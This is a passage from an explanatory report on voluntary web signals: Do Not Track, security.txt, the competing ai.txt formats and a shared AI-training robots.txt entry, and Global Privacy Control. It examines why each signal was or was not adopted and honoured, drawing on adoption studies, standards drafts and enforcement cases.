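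Narayanan's basic point holds even if the threat faded later than he suggests. If the talks failed, the industry kept its existing business and its own opt-out programme, while the advocates got nothing. He was looking back after several years, but some observers had seen the problem at the time. Consumer Watchdog carried a warning that advertisers might simply be waiting out the clock, since without a deal their own weak rules would become the standard by default. ClickZ's *Online Advertising, BATNAs & the Failure of Do Not Track*, a column for the advertising trade, also blamed misaligned interests more than W3C's procedures. (A BATNA is a negotiator's best alternative to a negotiated agreement.)

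Mayer noticed that each side made concessions when events outside the talks threatened it. Privacy advocates gave ground when Microsoft's default seemed likely to end the negotiations. The advertising industry hinted at concessions when browser makers and others seemed likely to adopt technical countermeasures against tracking. This is one participant's recollection, but it suggests that the industry would respond to a credible penalty, even one not imposed by law.

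### Privacy Badger and the turn to blocking

EFF tried to supply a penalty itself. Its browser extension, Privacy Badger, sends the Do Not Track header and watches for third parties that appear on several of the sites a person visits. If a third party seems to be tracking the person, the extension blocks it, which usually blocks its advertisements too. A company can avoid this by publishing EFF's Do Not Track policy at a fixed address on its own domain:

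```
https://ads.example.com/.well-known/dnt-policy.txt
```

The policy commits the company not to track people who send the header unless they give clear and informed consent. It allows exceptions for purposes such as security and fraud prevention, and limits how long the company may keep data. When Privacy Badger finds the policy on a domain, it stops blocking that domain. EFF describes this as a way for companies that play fair to reach users they otherwise could not.

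Privacy Badger thus tied the user's request to the company's description of its own practices, and gave companies a reason to honour the request. It also fixed the header's meaning for any company that wanted to be unblocked. As with P3P, however, a dishonest company could publish the policy and break it.

EFF launched the policy in August 2015 with partners including Medium, the search engine DuckDuckGo and the analytics company Mixpanel. Adzerk became the first advertising company to announce support that autumn. Few others seem to have followed, and Hoyt concluded in 2020 that the idea had not taken off with advertisers. A likely reason is that an advertising company that complied gained access only to Privacy Badger's users, but had to change how it treated everyone who sent the header. EFF hoped that other blocking tools would check for the policy too, which would have given complying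 companies access to more users.

Browser makers moved towards blocking without offering such a bargain. Apple gradually restricted third-party cookies in Safari, Mozilla added similar protections to Firefox in September 2019, and Microsoft included tracking prevention in its new Edge browser in January 2020. Mayer, frustrated with the talks, had already turned to cookie blocking, which he told AdExchanger "doesn't require everyone to agree on it".

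In March 2019 Safari became the first major browser to drop the Do Not Track setting. Apple said trackers could use the header for fingerprinting, which means recognising a browser by its combination of settings. If 9% of visitors send the header, as on Gizmodo's sites, a tracker that sees it can narrow its search to about an eleventh of visitors. Turning the setting on could therefore make people slightly easier to track.

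## Why is security.txt useful where it exists but still rare?

Security.txt usually benefits both sides, unlike Do Not Track, which lost money for the advertising companies that honoured it. An organisation wants to hear about its security holes, and the person who finds one wants someone to report it to. Yet only about 1% of the million most popular websites publish the file, and many of the files contain errors or are out of date.

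### Finding somebody to tell

Someone who discovers a flaw in a company's website often can't find the people responsible for fixing it. Bourne and Lodge (2020) admit in *Scanning for UK gov security.txt files* that they have emailed random contacts, sent tweets, phoned the sales number and looked for the head of IT on LinkedIn. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (2020) reports that 62% of the vulnerable domains in its study had no security contact in any source the team searched. The team had to ask a national response centre to pass on the warnings.

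An older convention is to write to "security@" followed by the domain name. Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025), in *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, tried this in 2023 with 26 of Germany's largest listed companies, and 12 of the messages bounced. Domain registration (WHOIS) records sometimes list an address for complaints about abuse. Findlay and Abdou, in *Characterizing the Adoption of Security.txt Files And their Applications to Vulnerability Notification*, retrieved 2,477 of these addresses for sites with a security.txt file, and none matched the contact in the file.

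### What the file contains

Foudil and Shafranovich first proposed the format in 2017, and the IETF published it as RFC 9116 in April 2022. A typical file looks like this:

```
Contact: mailto:security@example.com
Contact: https://example.com/report
Expires: 2027-06-30T00:00:00Z
Encryption: https://example.com/pgp-key.txt
Policy: https://example.com/disclosure-policy
Preferred-Languages: en, fr
Canonical: https://example.com/.well-known/security.txt
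```

Only the Contact and Expires fields are mandatory. Contacts appear in order of preference. Encryption links to a key for sending confidential reports, and Policy links to the organisation's rules for researchers. Canonical gives the file's address, so that anyone who finds a copy elsewhere can tell where it belongs. Two more fields let an organisation thank people who reported flaws and advertise security jobs. IANA's *security.txt Fields* (2021), the official list, has since gained a field that links to an organisation's machine-readable security advisories.

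A security.txt file applies only to the domain that serves it, so a file on example.com doesn't cover shop.example.com. The file doesn't give anyone permission to test the site for flaws, although the policy it links to may.

### Little to gain from a false address

A wrong contact address, unlike a false P3P statement, mostly hurts the organisation that publishes it, so most bad files are probably careless mistakes. Findlay and Abdou found 56 files that gave the contact as security@example.com, the sample address from the format's own website.

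Security.txt can still be abused. Few owners add the recommended digital signature, so an intruder could often replace the file unnoticed. Poteat and Li (2021), in *Who You Gonna Call?*, found signatures on 185 of 7,506 domains and could verify 125 of those signatures. A malicious site can also list a stranger's address to flood that person with reports.

An organisation may also publish the file before it is ready to deal with reports. One German company told Neef and colleagues in the survey that it had put up a security.txt file as a short-term measure while it was still setting up a process for handling reports. A researcher who reads the file can't tell whether such a process is working yet.

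### How many sites publish it

Poteat and Li fetched security.txt from the 100,000 most popular websites every week from January 2020 to April 2021, apart from a six-week interruption. About 1% had one. The share was 3–4% among the top 10,000, 8–10% among the top 1,000 and 11–16% among the top 100. Larger organisations have more to lose from a break-in and are more likely to have staff who can deal with reports. The shares hardly changed, partly because sites kept entering and leaving the list. Among a fixed set of sites, adoption grew slowly.

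The 7,506 domains had only 2,192 different files between them, and one file appeared on 2,025 domains. The largest groups belonged to Tumblr, Google and Shoptet, a Czech platform for online shops. *security.txt the web's unsung guardian*, a count by the data company Dataprovider, found the file on 209,000 of 38.7 million business sites (0.5%), but on 7% of those in the Czech Republic and 5% in Slovakia. Platforms like Shoptet may explain the higher rates in those two countries.

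Findlay and Abdou checked the top million domains in late 2021, when the standard was still a draft that changed every few months. Their software accepted a file if it satisfied any version of the draft, but only 4,864 domains (0.49%) had a valid file, and 560 of those met the latest version. Another 900 files were useless because they named no contact.

Two companies have published later counts. URIports, which sells a service that checks security.txt files, scanned the top million domains in April 2024 for *Security.txt Adoption and Frequent Implementation Mistakes* and again for *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025). The most recent figure is in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* by Helme (2026), who runs a web security monitoring company.

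| Scan | Domains with a file | Valid files |
|---|---|---|
| Findlay and Abdou, December 2021 | – | 4,864 |
| URIports, April 2024 | 6,816 (0.7%) | 19%, or about 1,300 |
| URIports, 2025 | 12,510 (1.25%) | 44%, or about 5,500 |
| Helme, June 2026 | – | 9,927 (1.2% of the 819,002 sites that responded) |

URIports counted nearly twice as many security.txt files after about a year, and roughly four times as many valid ones. The increase in valid files is hard to reconcile with the error rates URIports lists, most of which changed little. The share of files without an expiry date fell only from 46% to 45%, and the share with an expired date fell from 18% to 13%. URIports may have changed its test between the scans.

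Helme reports much slower growth, about 10% in four years. That implies roughly 9,000 valid files in 2022, more than all the files, valid or invalid, that URIports found in 2024, so the two must be counting differently. They agree that about one popular site in a hundred has the file, but it is unclear how fast that share is growing.

### What the expiry date does, and what it costs

Foudil and Shafranovich warn that having no security.txt file may be better than having an outdated one. A researcher who finds no file keeps looking for a contact, but one who trusts an old address may send details of an unfixed flaw to a former employee, or to whoever has since bought the domain. The file includes an expiry date so that researchers know when to stop trusting it.

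A security.txt file has an expiry date, so somebody has to renew it, normally at least once a year, even if nothing in it has changed. If nobody does, cautious researchers or their software may ignore a contact address that still works.

Many owners avoid this work. Poteat and Li found an expiry date on only 1.7% of domains and questioned whether the field was worth having. That figure overstates owners' negligence, since the date was still optional in a draft from February 2020 and many files were probably older than the rule. But URIports found that 45% of files still had no date in 2025, three years after the final standard made it mandatory. Other owners choose a date so distant that it has no effect, and Findlay and Abdou found files that expire in 2099 and 2222.

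Software can renew the expiry date automatically. *State of the Security.txt* (ziyadedher, 2022) reports that the bug-reporting platform HackerOne replaces its own file about once a week. Automatic renewal prevents accidental expiry, but the new date shows only that a script is running. The date would be more informative if the script first sent a test message to the contact address and renewed the file only after a person replied.

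Default files create a similar problem. Findlay and Abdou found 34 files that listed the contact address of Moodle, a learning platform, and had expired or were about to. The files had apparently come with Moodle's software. A platform that supplies the file has to keep updating it on every customer's site.

Despite these costs, *DNS Security TXT, Five Years On* (2026) copies the expiry-date requirement into a related format, which publishes security contacts in the domain name system (the internet's address book). A scan in July 2026 found only 181 domains using that format.

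### Unwanted reports

A published address also attracts people looking for easy money, who can collect addresses from security.txt files, run an automatic scanner on each site and send whatever it finds with a request for payment. ziyadedher, who worked at the software company Asana, wrote that many of the reports Asana received were bogus and that fewer than 7.5% reached its security team. Customer support staff and an outside company filtered out the rest. But Asana also paid rewards for valid reports, which would attract bad ones even without the file.

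Not every company has this experience. Neef and colleagues asked Germany's 40 largest listed companies about their programmes for receiving reports, and eight answered. Of the five that estimated how many reports were valid, three said 80–100%, one said 60–80% and one said 20–40%. Companies with well-run programmes may have been more willing to reply. Several of the eight complained about staff costs and a lack of qualified people, problems that would be worse for a small firm.

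Language models can make the problem worse, since they can in seconds write a plausible report about a flaw that doesn't exist, while an expert may need hours to rule it out. Foudil and Shafranovich already warned in 2022 about reports sent automatically without human analysis. None of the adoption studies counts AI-written reports, so their effect on adoption, if any, is unknown. Poteat and Li found that 5.2% of the sites that had ever published the file later removed it while staying online. They suspected that spam or poor reports were the reason but did not ask the owners.

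Fear of spam can't explain most of the missing files, though. Spammers could often guess the address without the file, since 46% of the email addresses Poteat and Li found began with "security@". A trial at German universities suggests that inattention matters more.

Eckstein, Rosenauer and colleagues, in *RFC 9116 („security.txt“) an deutschen Hochschulservern*, randomly divided 400 universities without a security.txt file into five groups. In March 2023 they emailed four groups to recommend publishing one and kept the fifth as a control. After 100 days, 21 of the emailed universities had published the file, and none in the control group had. If the emails had no effect, the chance that none of the 21 would be in the control group, which held a fifth of the universities, would be about 0.8²¹, or 1%.

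Adding instructions or naming neighbouring universities that already had the file made no clear difference. The emails described the job as taking a few minutes, but about 93% of the universities contacted did nothing in those 100 days. Most never replied, and some messages may not have reached anyone who ran the website. A later email explaining the study prompted more universities to add the file. By March 2024, 59 of Germany's 420 universities had it, up from 20 a year earlier.

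### Where governments have pushed

Adoption is much higher in some groups that governments have pressed to accept reports. Since May 2023, public bodies in the Netherlands have had to publish the file or explain why they don't. Switzerland's national cybersecurity centre only recommends it, but *The Swiss security.txt landscape* (daniiiol, 2026) found that 21 of the 26 cantons published a security contact.

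The largest recorded increase is among the 40 German companies that Neef and colleagues studied. Ten had the file in spring 2023, and 35 had it in January 2025. Two European Union laws were approaching: the NIS2 Directive on the security of important organisations, and the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of products. Both cover vulnerability handling and do not depend on this particular file, but publishing one is an easy first step. Germany had not yet written NIS2 into national law, so the companies acted before it bound them.

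The link to the laws is plausible but unproven. Only two of the eight companies that answered the survey mentioned legal compliance as a benefit. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that their own letters and emails in 2023 may have prompted some companies to act.

A government that wants organisations to accept reports of security flaws doesn't have to require security.txt. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), which compares disclosure rules in Chile, the United States, the EU and Britain, counts the file as one way to pass its most basic test. An organisation can also pass by advertising a security mailbox or running a bug-bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws.

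### Does the file speed up repairs?

Nobody seems to have shown that security.txt leads to more flaws being fixed. There is good evidence that site owners fix more flaws when somebody reports them, which is part of the argument for the file. In *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), about half of the website operators who received a warning repaired all the reported problems within a month, compared with 4.3% of those who received none. But the experiment compared ways of sending the warning and did not test security.txt.

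*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviewed 15 large efforts to report flaws and found that locating the right contact was still a major obstacle. In the campaigns that relied on bulk email, recipients fixed about 2% to 57% of the vulnerable systems. The highest rate was for Heartbleed, a flaw that had already been in the news for three weeks, so many owners might have fixed it anyway. The senders mostly took addresses from WHOIS, guessed them or looked them up by hand, so these rates don't show what security.txt would have achieved.

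A published security address seems more likely to reach someone than a guessed one. Neef and colleagues sent a questionnaire to companies' security teams in 2023. Four of the ten companies with a published address completed it, while none of the 26 with a guessed address did. The sample is small, and answering a survey is different from repairing a flaw. Companies that publish an address may also be better organised.

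A simple comparison of repair times would be skewed because sites with the file tend to be larger and better staffed, and would probably repair flaws faster even without it. In a fair test, researchers would encourage a random selection of sites to publish the file, as Eckstein and colleagues did, and then compare how quickly the encouraged sites and the others fixed flaws that researchers reported. The test would need far more sites than the German trial, in which the emails produced only 21 new files.

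## Why did ai.txt not take hold when other AI training opt-outs gained support?

About one in a hundred popular websites publishes security.txt, and far fewer publish ai.txt. Honouring ai.txt would mean giving up training data, and none of the largest AI companies ever committed to reading it. In October 2026, four of them promised to honour a different opt-out, a new robots.txt entry that an Anthropic engineer had written. The promise required little change, because each company already had its own way for site owners to refuse training.

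### Five files with one name

Spawning, a company that made opt-out tools, released the first ai.txt in 2023 because robots.txt often failed to keep images out of AI training. Developers of image models often start from a ready-made dataset such as LAION-5B, which lists about 5.8 billion image addresses with captions. Their software then downloads each image from the site that hosts it. According to Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*, this software usually doesn't read robots.txt. A crawler may have read the file when the dataset was compiled, but adding a rule later doesn't remove an image's address from the dataset.

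Spawning's launch post, *ai.txt*, proposed that software check the new file on the site hosting a picture when downloading it. The owner could then withdraw permission at any time, even if a crawler had found the picture through a link on another site. The file could not protect copies on sites the owner didn't control.

This advantage mattered much less for text. A crawler that saves a web page also saves its words, so a developer can train a language model on them without a second visit to the site during which it could check ai.txt.

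Later proposals reused the name for other purposes. Nottingham's 2024 suggestion and the rule language that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 came up in the first section. Cardillo (2026), in *AI.TXT*, submitted a longer format to the IETF in June. In a shortened version of Cardillo's example, a news site allows training on its free articles, sells access to the rest and doesn't let OpenAI train on any of them:

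```
Training: conditional
Training-Allow: /articles/free/*
Training-Deny: /articles/premium/*
Training-Fee: https://newsdaily.com/ai-licensing

Agent: GPTBot
  Training: deny
```

A guide for website owners, Lumar's *ai.txt*, describes yet another version, from Geodocs, that deals with attribution.

| Version | What it adds to robots.txt |
|---|---|
| Spawning, 2023 | A check when software downloads a picture or other media file |
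| Nottingham, 2024 | One refusal that applies to all AI crawlers |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Separate rules for training, indexing and summarising, down to parts of a page |
| Cardillo, 2026 | Separate rules for training, indexing and caching, plus licences, fees, attribution and request rates |
| Geodocs, 2026 | How an AI system should credit the site |

These versions are easy to confuse. Spawning's file belongs at the top level of a site and Cardillo's in the /.well-known/ folder, so software that looks for one will miss the other. The Geodocs example includes the line "Allow: /", which software written for Spawning's version might treat as permission to train on the whole site. If a Cardillo file has no Training line, the site refuses training, whereas crawlers may fetch any page that robots.txt doesn't mention.

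### Four publishers out of 502

Lumar reports that Originality.ai found 397 ai.txt files among more than 3 million websites in May 2026, or fewer than one per 7,500 sites. Most of the files followed Spawning's version of ai.txt.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, checked 502 publishers' sites for an ai.txt file. IPTC's */ai.txt* lists four sites that had one (0.8%): Benin Web TV, the Rio Times in Brazil, and the Danish newspapers Ekstra Bladet and Politiken. IPTC recorded only whether the file existed, so any of the four might permit training. It also looked only at the top level of each site, so it would have missed Cardillo's version.

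Few publishers used ai.txt, but many objected to AI and used robots.txt to refuse it, because the makers of the main AI crawlers had said they would read that file. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 49% used robots.txt to bar at least one of the 63 bots it tracks, and 38% barred GPTBot.

### Why neither side went first

An ai.txt file helps a website owner only if AI developers read it. The IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) says that a recipient that doesn't recognise the method used to state a preference "will remain ignorant of that preference". When Spawning launched ai.txt, it named the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI as partners, but the companies whose crawlers publishers most wanted to keep out did not join. Because so few developers read the file, few website owners wrote one, which gave other developers little reason to start checking for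 it.

Shops and customers may each hesitate to adopt a new payment card until the other group does, but once enough customers carry it, shops gain by accepting it. An AI company doesn't gain in this way from an opt-out file, because each additional site that publishes one is another site whose content the company would have to give up. Wide adoption of ai.txt would therefore have attracted large AI companies only if it had also brought legal or public pressure.

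The largest companies offered their own controls instead of adopting ai.txt. In 2023 OpenAI documented GPTBot, and Google announced Google-Extended in *An update on web publisher controls*. Microsoft gave new meanings to two existing page tags, NOCACHE and NOARCHIVE, in *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content*. Spawning had warned that large developers might each choose their own preferred method and leave owners to opt out one company at a time. Once the companies did this, an owner could get a definite result by adding two lines to robots.txt and had even less reason to add ai.txt.

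*Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (Keller, 2026) reports that Spawning, which created ai.txt, appears to have stopped operating in the summer of 2025. Some ai.txt files are still online, but the service that passed their contents to developers is gone.

An earlier attempt aimed at search engines, the Automated Content Access Protocol, also never caught on. It was an elaborate set of rules for the use of publishers' content (Fox, 2026, *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*).

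### Too many ways to refuse

Owners had several alternatives to ai.txt. One was the noai tag, which DeviantArt, a website for artists, introduced in 2022. An owner puts it in a page's code or in a header sent with an image, so it can apply to a single work. No standards body has adopted it.

TDMRep, from a W3C community group, is a small file that lets owners use their right under EU law to opt out of text and data mining. Its designers wrote it before the rise of generative AI, so its opt-out covers all such mining and has no separate category for AI training. Only nine publishers in IPTC's survey had the file, and eight of them also barred AI bots in robots.txt.

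People often mention llms.txt alongside these signals, but site owners can't use it to refuse training. Jeremy Howard proposed it in 2024 to point language models to a site's most useful pages.

Two more sets of terms appeared in 2025. Cloudflare's Content Signals let site owners allow or refuse three uses in robots.txt: search, ai-input (using a page to answer someone's question) and ai-train. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a format backed mainly by American publishers, adds terms for licences and payment. RSL first based its list of uses on an IETF draft, then replaced that list within months with Cloudflare's terms, according to Keller, who co-edits the IETF's vocabulary and so has a stake in the matter. The published versions of RSL show the change.

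With each new format, developers have to write more software and owners have to keep more files consistent. By March 2026, IPTC was recommending thirteen techniques to publishers who wanted to opt out. If two of an owner's files conflict, a developer may not know which to follow, and Cardillo leaves that question open.

### The dispute over categories

The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 to agree on one vocabulary and a way to attach it to web content. The group was supposed to finish by September. When its chairs asked for final comments that month, several participants raised fundamental objections, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). They argued that AI is a technique, and that refusing its use makes about as much sense as refusing a particular programming language. Search engines use AI throughout their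 systems, even to produce a plain list of links.

The editors responded with categories based on purpose. One covered training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Another covered AI systems' answers to users. A third, search, covered results that link to the source and quote it word for word without summarising it.

Participants still disagreed on three points, which Keller sets out in detail:

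- **AI answers.** Publishers wanted to refuse uses such as summaries, which can replace a visit to their sites. AI developers objected. Some public-interest groups also worried that owners would gain more control over public content than copyright gives them.
- **Search.** Publishers wanted to stay in search results while opting out of AI. Companies that run both search engines and AI models replied that they could no longer separate the two.
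- **A general refusal.** Some participants wanted a category that would cover future uses nobody had thought of yet. Others feared it would block legitimate ones.

Some participants also worried that European law might make the group's voluntary format mandatory. After meetings in Zurich and Montreal failed to settle the matter, the chairs cut the draft to two categories, training and search.

Progress was slow in 2026. The August version of *AI Preference Vocabulary*, by Keller and Thomson, still carried a warning in capital letters that it did not reflect the group's consensus. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that after a meeting at the end of that month, the group was close to agreeing on a definition of training and had mostly settled the one for search. The argument over AI answers continued.

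### One entry for four companies

On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a ten-page draft to the IETF, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced the same day that they would honour the entry it describes, and Kelley told the working group that Anthropic had begun to implement it. This is Kelley's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
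Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line names a use of the content where robots.txt normally names a crawler. Here the owner refuses AI training on everything on the site except the press kit. The usual robots.txt rules for matching paths apply, and a crawler that doesn't recognize the name skips the group, as it would skip rules for any other bot.

The working group already had its own way to put preferences in robots.txt, a new line called Content-Usage, described in *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026). But Google's software ignores lines it doesn't recognise, as *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) points out. Kelley's entry uses no new kinds of line, so many existing crawlers could read it without new parsing software.

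The companies gave different starting dates, which Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, collected from their announcements:

| Company | When it will honour the entry |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 |
| Google | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | Work has started; no date |

Cooper notes that the draft has no official status at the IETF, where anyone can submit a draft and people submit more than 1,000 a year. She adds that its lack of status may not matter if four of the largest search and AI companies support it.

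### What the entry covers

According to *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026), training here means using content to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model. An AI assistant that fetches a page to answer a question doesn't do this, so an owner can't use the entry to refuse such visits. Cooper finds the lack of a search category more surprising, since Google and Microsoft together control almost the entire web search market and could have made it easy for owners to declare that they allow search but not training.

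| Vocabulary | Training | AI answers | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's Content Signals, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IETF editors' proposal, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IETF draft, end of 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shared entry, October 2026 | Yes | No | No |

Existing opt-outs don't carry over, because robots.txt rules under `User-agent: *` never apply to the new name. A site that blocks every crawler this way therefore expresses no preference about training until its owner adds an entry for that name. Similarly, a site owner who has blocked only Google-Extended has expressed no preference to OpenAI or Microsoft.

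The entry will also have different effects at different companies. Google plans to treat it as a block on Google-Extended, which covers both training and grounding (looking up web pages to support an answer) in its Gemini assistant. If an owner refuses training, their pages may therefore disappear from Gemini's cited sources too. The owner can avoid this by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but that would apparently also let Google train on the pages.

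Microsoft will offer a separate preference for grounding. It will also stop treating its 2023 tags as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, according to Rijo, so site owners who rely on those tags will have to act to stay opted out.

### What publishers object to

Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on publishers' technical standards, objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless an owner refuses. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that he also called companies' backing of a draft before the IETF had reviewed it "the antithesis" of the standards process. Meta has not committed to the entry.

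Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents publishers, called the entry "window dressing", though he saw some value in having one more control. The four companies have not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl, so the entry has the same gap as earlier robots.txt rules.

Violations will be harder to detect. If an owner bars GPTBot and it fetches a page anyway, the visit appears in the site's server records. The new entry doesn't bar crawlers from fetching the page, so Google's crawler, for instance, may still collect it for search, and the owner can't see whether Google later trains on it. The chance of detection, p, falls close to zero unless somebody can inspect the company's training data.

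The visibility firm ScalePost found that 0.15% of about 1 billion requests from the four companies' crawlers in 30 days were for robots.txt, or about 1.5 million requests. ScalePost tracked somewhat more than 50 publisher sites, so each site received an average of a little under 1,000 of these requests a day. The companies would therefore learn of a new entry quickly, but the figure doesn't show whether they would obey it.

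### Why did the companies agree now?

In their announcements, the companies gave convenience as the reason, saying that owners would no longer have to write separate rules for every AI developer. But owners had been complaining about this since 2023, so convenience doesn't explain the timing.

Progress in the working group is a better explanation. By the autumn of 2026, the group was closer to agreeing on a definition of training than of any other use, and Kelley borrowed that definition. The companies could support it without waiting for the dispute over AI answers to end.

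The concession was also small. All four companies already let owners refuse training, so they would lose only the content of owners who had not used those controls. Of the 194 publishers in IPTC's survey that barred OpenAI's GPTBot, 86% also barred Anthropic's ClaudeBot, so within this group the shared entry would make it easier to refuse Anthropic only for the other 14%. The companies could lose more content on the wider web, where owners who never kept up with lists of crawlers might use a single entry.

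Regulators may have added pressure. By June 2026, Britain's competition authority had ordered Google to give websites more control over AI features in search, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. That order can't explain what OpenAI or Anthropic did, and it concerned search features, which the new entry doesn't cover. The European Commission's effort to identify opt-out formats that AI companies should respect is more relevant, because it affects all four companies. A format they had already agreed to support would be an obvious candidate.

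The companies may also have wanted to act before Cloudflare's Content Signals became the norm. The signals were already on millions of domains, according to Cardillo, and they let owners refuse AI answers as well as training. If the narrower entry becomes the norm instead, AI companies will face fewer refusals of AI answers, the use that many publishers now care about most. No company has given this as a reason, but it would be consistent with AI developers' opposition in the working group to a category for AI answers.

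## What changes when a law stands behind the signal?

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically almost the same signal as Do Not Track. Privacy researchers, browser makers and publishers introduced it in October 2020, and a browser sends it as a single header:

```
Sec-GPC: 1
```

Companies could ignore Do Not Track because no law defined what it meant or penalised them for ignoring it. California law does both for Global Privacy Control (GPC).

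### What a business has to do in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets residents tell businesses not to sell or share their personal information. Sharing means passing data to another company for advertising based on a person's activity across different sites. State regulations require a business to treat GPC as a valid opt-out for the browser or device that sends it. If the business knows who the person is, for instance from a login, the opt-out also covers that person.

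This is less than privacy advocates wanted from Do Not Track, since a site may still record its visitors' behaviour for its own use. But nobody had to negotiate a definition with the advertising industry before the signal could take effect. The law also specifies that the duty falls on businesses above a certain revenue and those that handle or sell a lot of personal data, so many small websites are exempt.

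Other states have followed. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating Global Privacy Control's Not-So-Simple Implementation* counted ten states that would require websites to honour GPC or a similar signal by the end of 2025. At least 385,000 websites now implement GPC, according to IAPP's *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU*, an article that argues for a European equivalent.

### The penalties so far

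California's attorney general and a separate regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, both enforce the law. These are the main cases in which a company failed to act on opt-outs:

| Date | Company | Sum | Alleged failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora, cosmetics retailer | $1.2 million | Did not disclose that it sold data, and did not process GPC signals |
| July 2025 | Healthline, health information site | $1.55 million | Kept sharing data after visitors had opted out |
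| September 2025 | Tractor Supply, farm and garden retailer | $1.35 million | Offered no effective opt-out, including through GPC |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | Applied opt-outs to only some of its services and devices |

According to the California Department of Justice, the Sephora case grew out of a sweep of companies that seemed to be ignoring GPC. Sephora had let other companies collect data about its customers in return for analytics and advertising services, and the attorney general treated this exchange as a sale. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) notes that Sephora failed to fix the problem within the 30 days the law then allowed. The law no longer includes that grace period.

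The Disney case concerned how far an opt-out reaches. WilmerHale's *California Attorney General Announces Largest CCPA Settlement* explains that Disney could recognise the devices connected to a customer's account but did not apply an opt-out across them, so someone who turned on GPC in a laptop's browser could still be tracked on a television. Opt-out requests sent through Disney's web form stopped its own targeted advertising, but outside advertising companies continued to receive data.

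Lowenstein Sandler sees the focus of the attorney general's seven CCPA settlements shifting from whether a company offered an opt-out to whether the opt-out worked throughout its systems. In September 2025, California and other states began a joint sweep for GPC violations and wrote to businesses that were refusing to honour opt-outs, according to IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*.

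### Does the threat of a fine produce compliance?

Hausladen, Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*. They repeatedly crawled 11,708 sites with GPC switched on and read four "privacy strings", short codes in which a site records whether a visitor has opted out. If a site still recorded the visitor as not opted out, it had apparently ignored the signal. Reflectiz, a company that sells web security, reports in its summary, *Over Half of Websites Don’t Respect User Privacy*, that 45% of sites respected the opt-out in April 2024.

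That is far better than Do Not Track, a header that only a handful of sites acted on. But the method can assess only sites that use at least one of the four codes, and those sites have already put some work into privacy compliance. A correct code also doesn't prove that the advertising companies receiving it stopped using the data.

A later audit by webXray, a company founded by a former Google privacy engineer, found that most popular sites kept tracking people after they opted out. PYMNTS quotes its description of "industrial-scale noncompliance" across thousands of sites. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that webXray sells its tool to lawyers who look for privacy violations, so it gains from finding many. The audit's evidence is also indirect. webXray criticises Google for setting cookies after an opt-out, but California law restricts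 the sale and sharing of data, and a cookie can have other uses.

Some of the failures are probably accidental. Cybersecurity Law Report mentions misconfigured software and faults in the systems that pass privacy signals between companies. A site owner may have bought a consent tool and assumed it handled GPC.

Fines are too rare to explain the 45% compliance rate by themselves. If 2,000 businesses ignored the signal and regulators penalised two of them each year, each business would face a 0.1% annual chance of a penalty. For a penalty as large as Disney's, the expected cost would be 0.001 × $2.75 million = $2,750 a year, and many businesses could earn more than that by selling the data. In practice regulators concentrate on large companies, so the chance is higher for those and close to zero for obscure ones. A settlement also brings legal fees and bad publicity. Still, many companies must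 be obeying because their lawyers tell them to, or because their consent software does it automatically. A law can work through those channels even when the expected fine is small, provided that someone occasionally pays one. P3P statements never had that kind of legal backing when they were most widely used.

Violations of GPC are easier to detect than violations of most of the other signals. A regulator can switch GPC on in a browser, open a website and see which outside companies the browser contacts. This test doesn't show data that the site passes on from its own servers, but it is enough to start an investigation.

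### Browsers must offer the signal from 2027

Californian websites had to honour opt-out signals, but browser makers did not have to provide one, as BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act (AB 566) Will Impact the* (2025) explains. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo voluntarily offered one, Global Privacy Control (GPC). Chrome and Safari, which most people use, had no such setting when California's governor signed the Opt Me Out Act in October 2025.

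Every browser, on desktop and mobile, must include the signal by 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026). The setting must be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure", in the Act's words, quoted in Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). The browser's maker must also explain how the signal works. In return, the maker is not liable when a website ignores the signal, according to IAPP's *California governor signs new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal*.

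The Act requires a setting that people can turn on, so it avoids the dispute over defaults that followed Microsoft's decision to send Do Not Track automatically. It is uncertain how many people will use the setting. In a survey reported in *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, 94% of participants said they would turn GPC on, and 81% correctly understood what it does. But privacy surveys tend to overstate use, and the participants were shown GPC, while browser users will have to find it in a menu.

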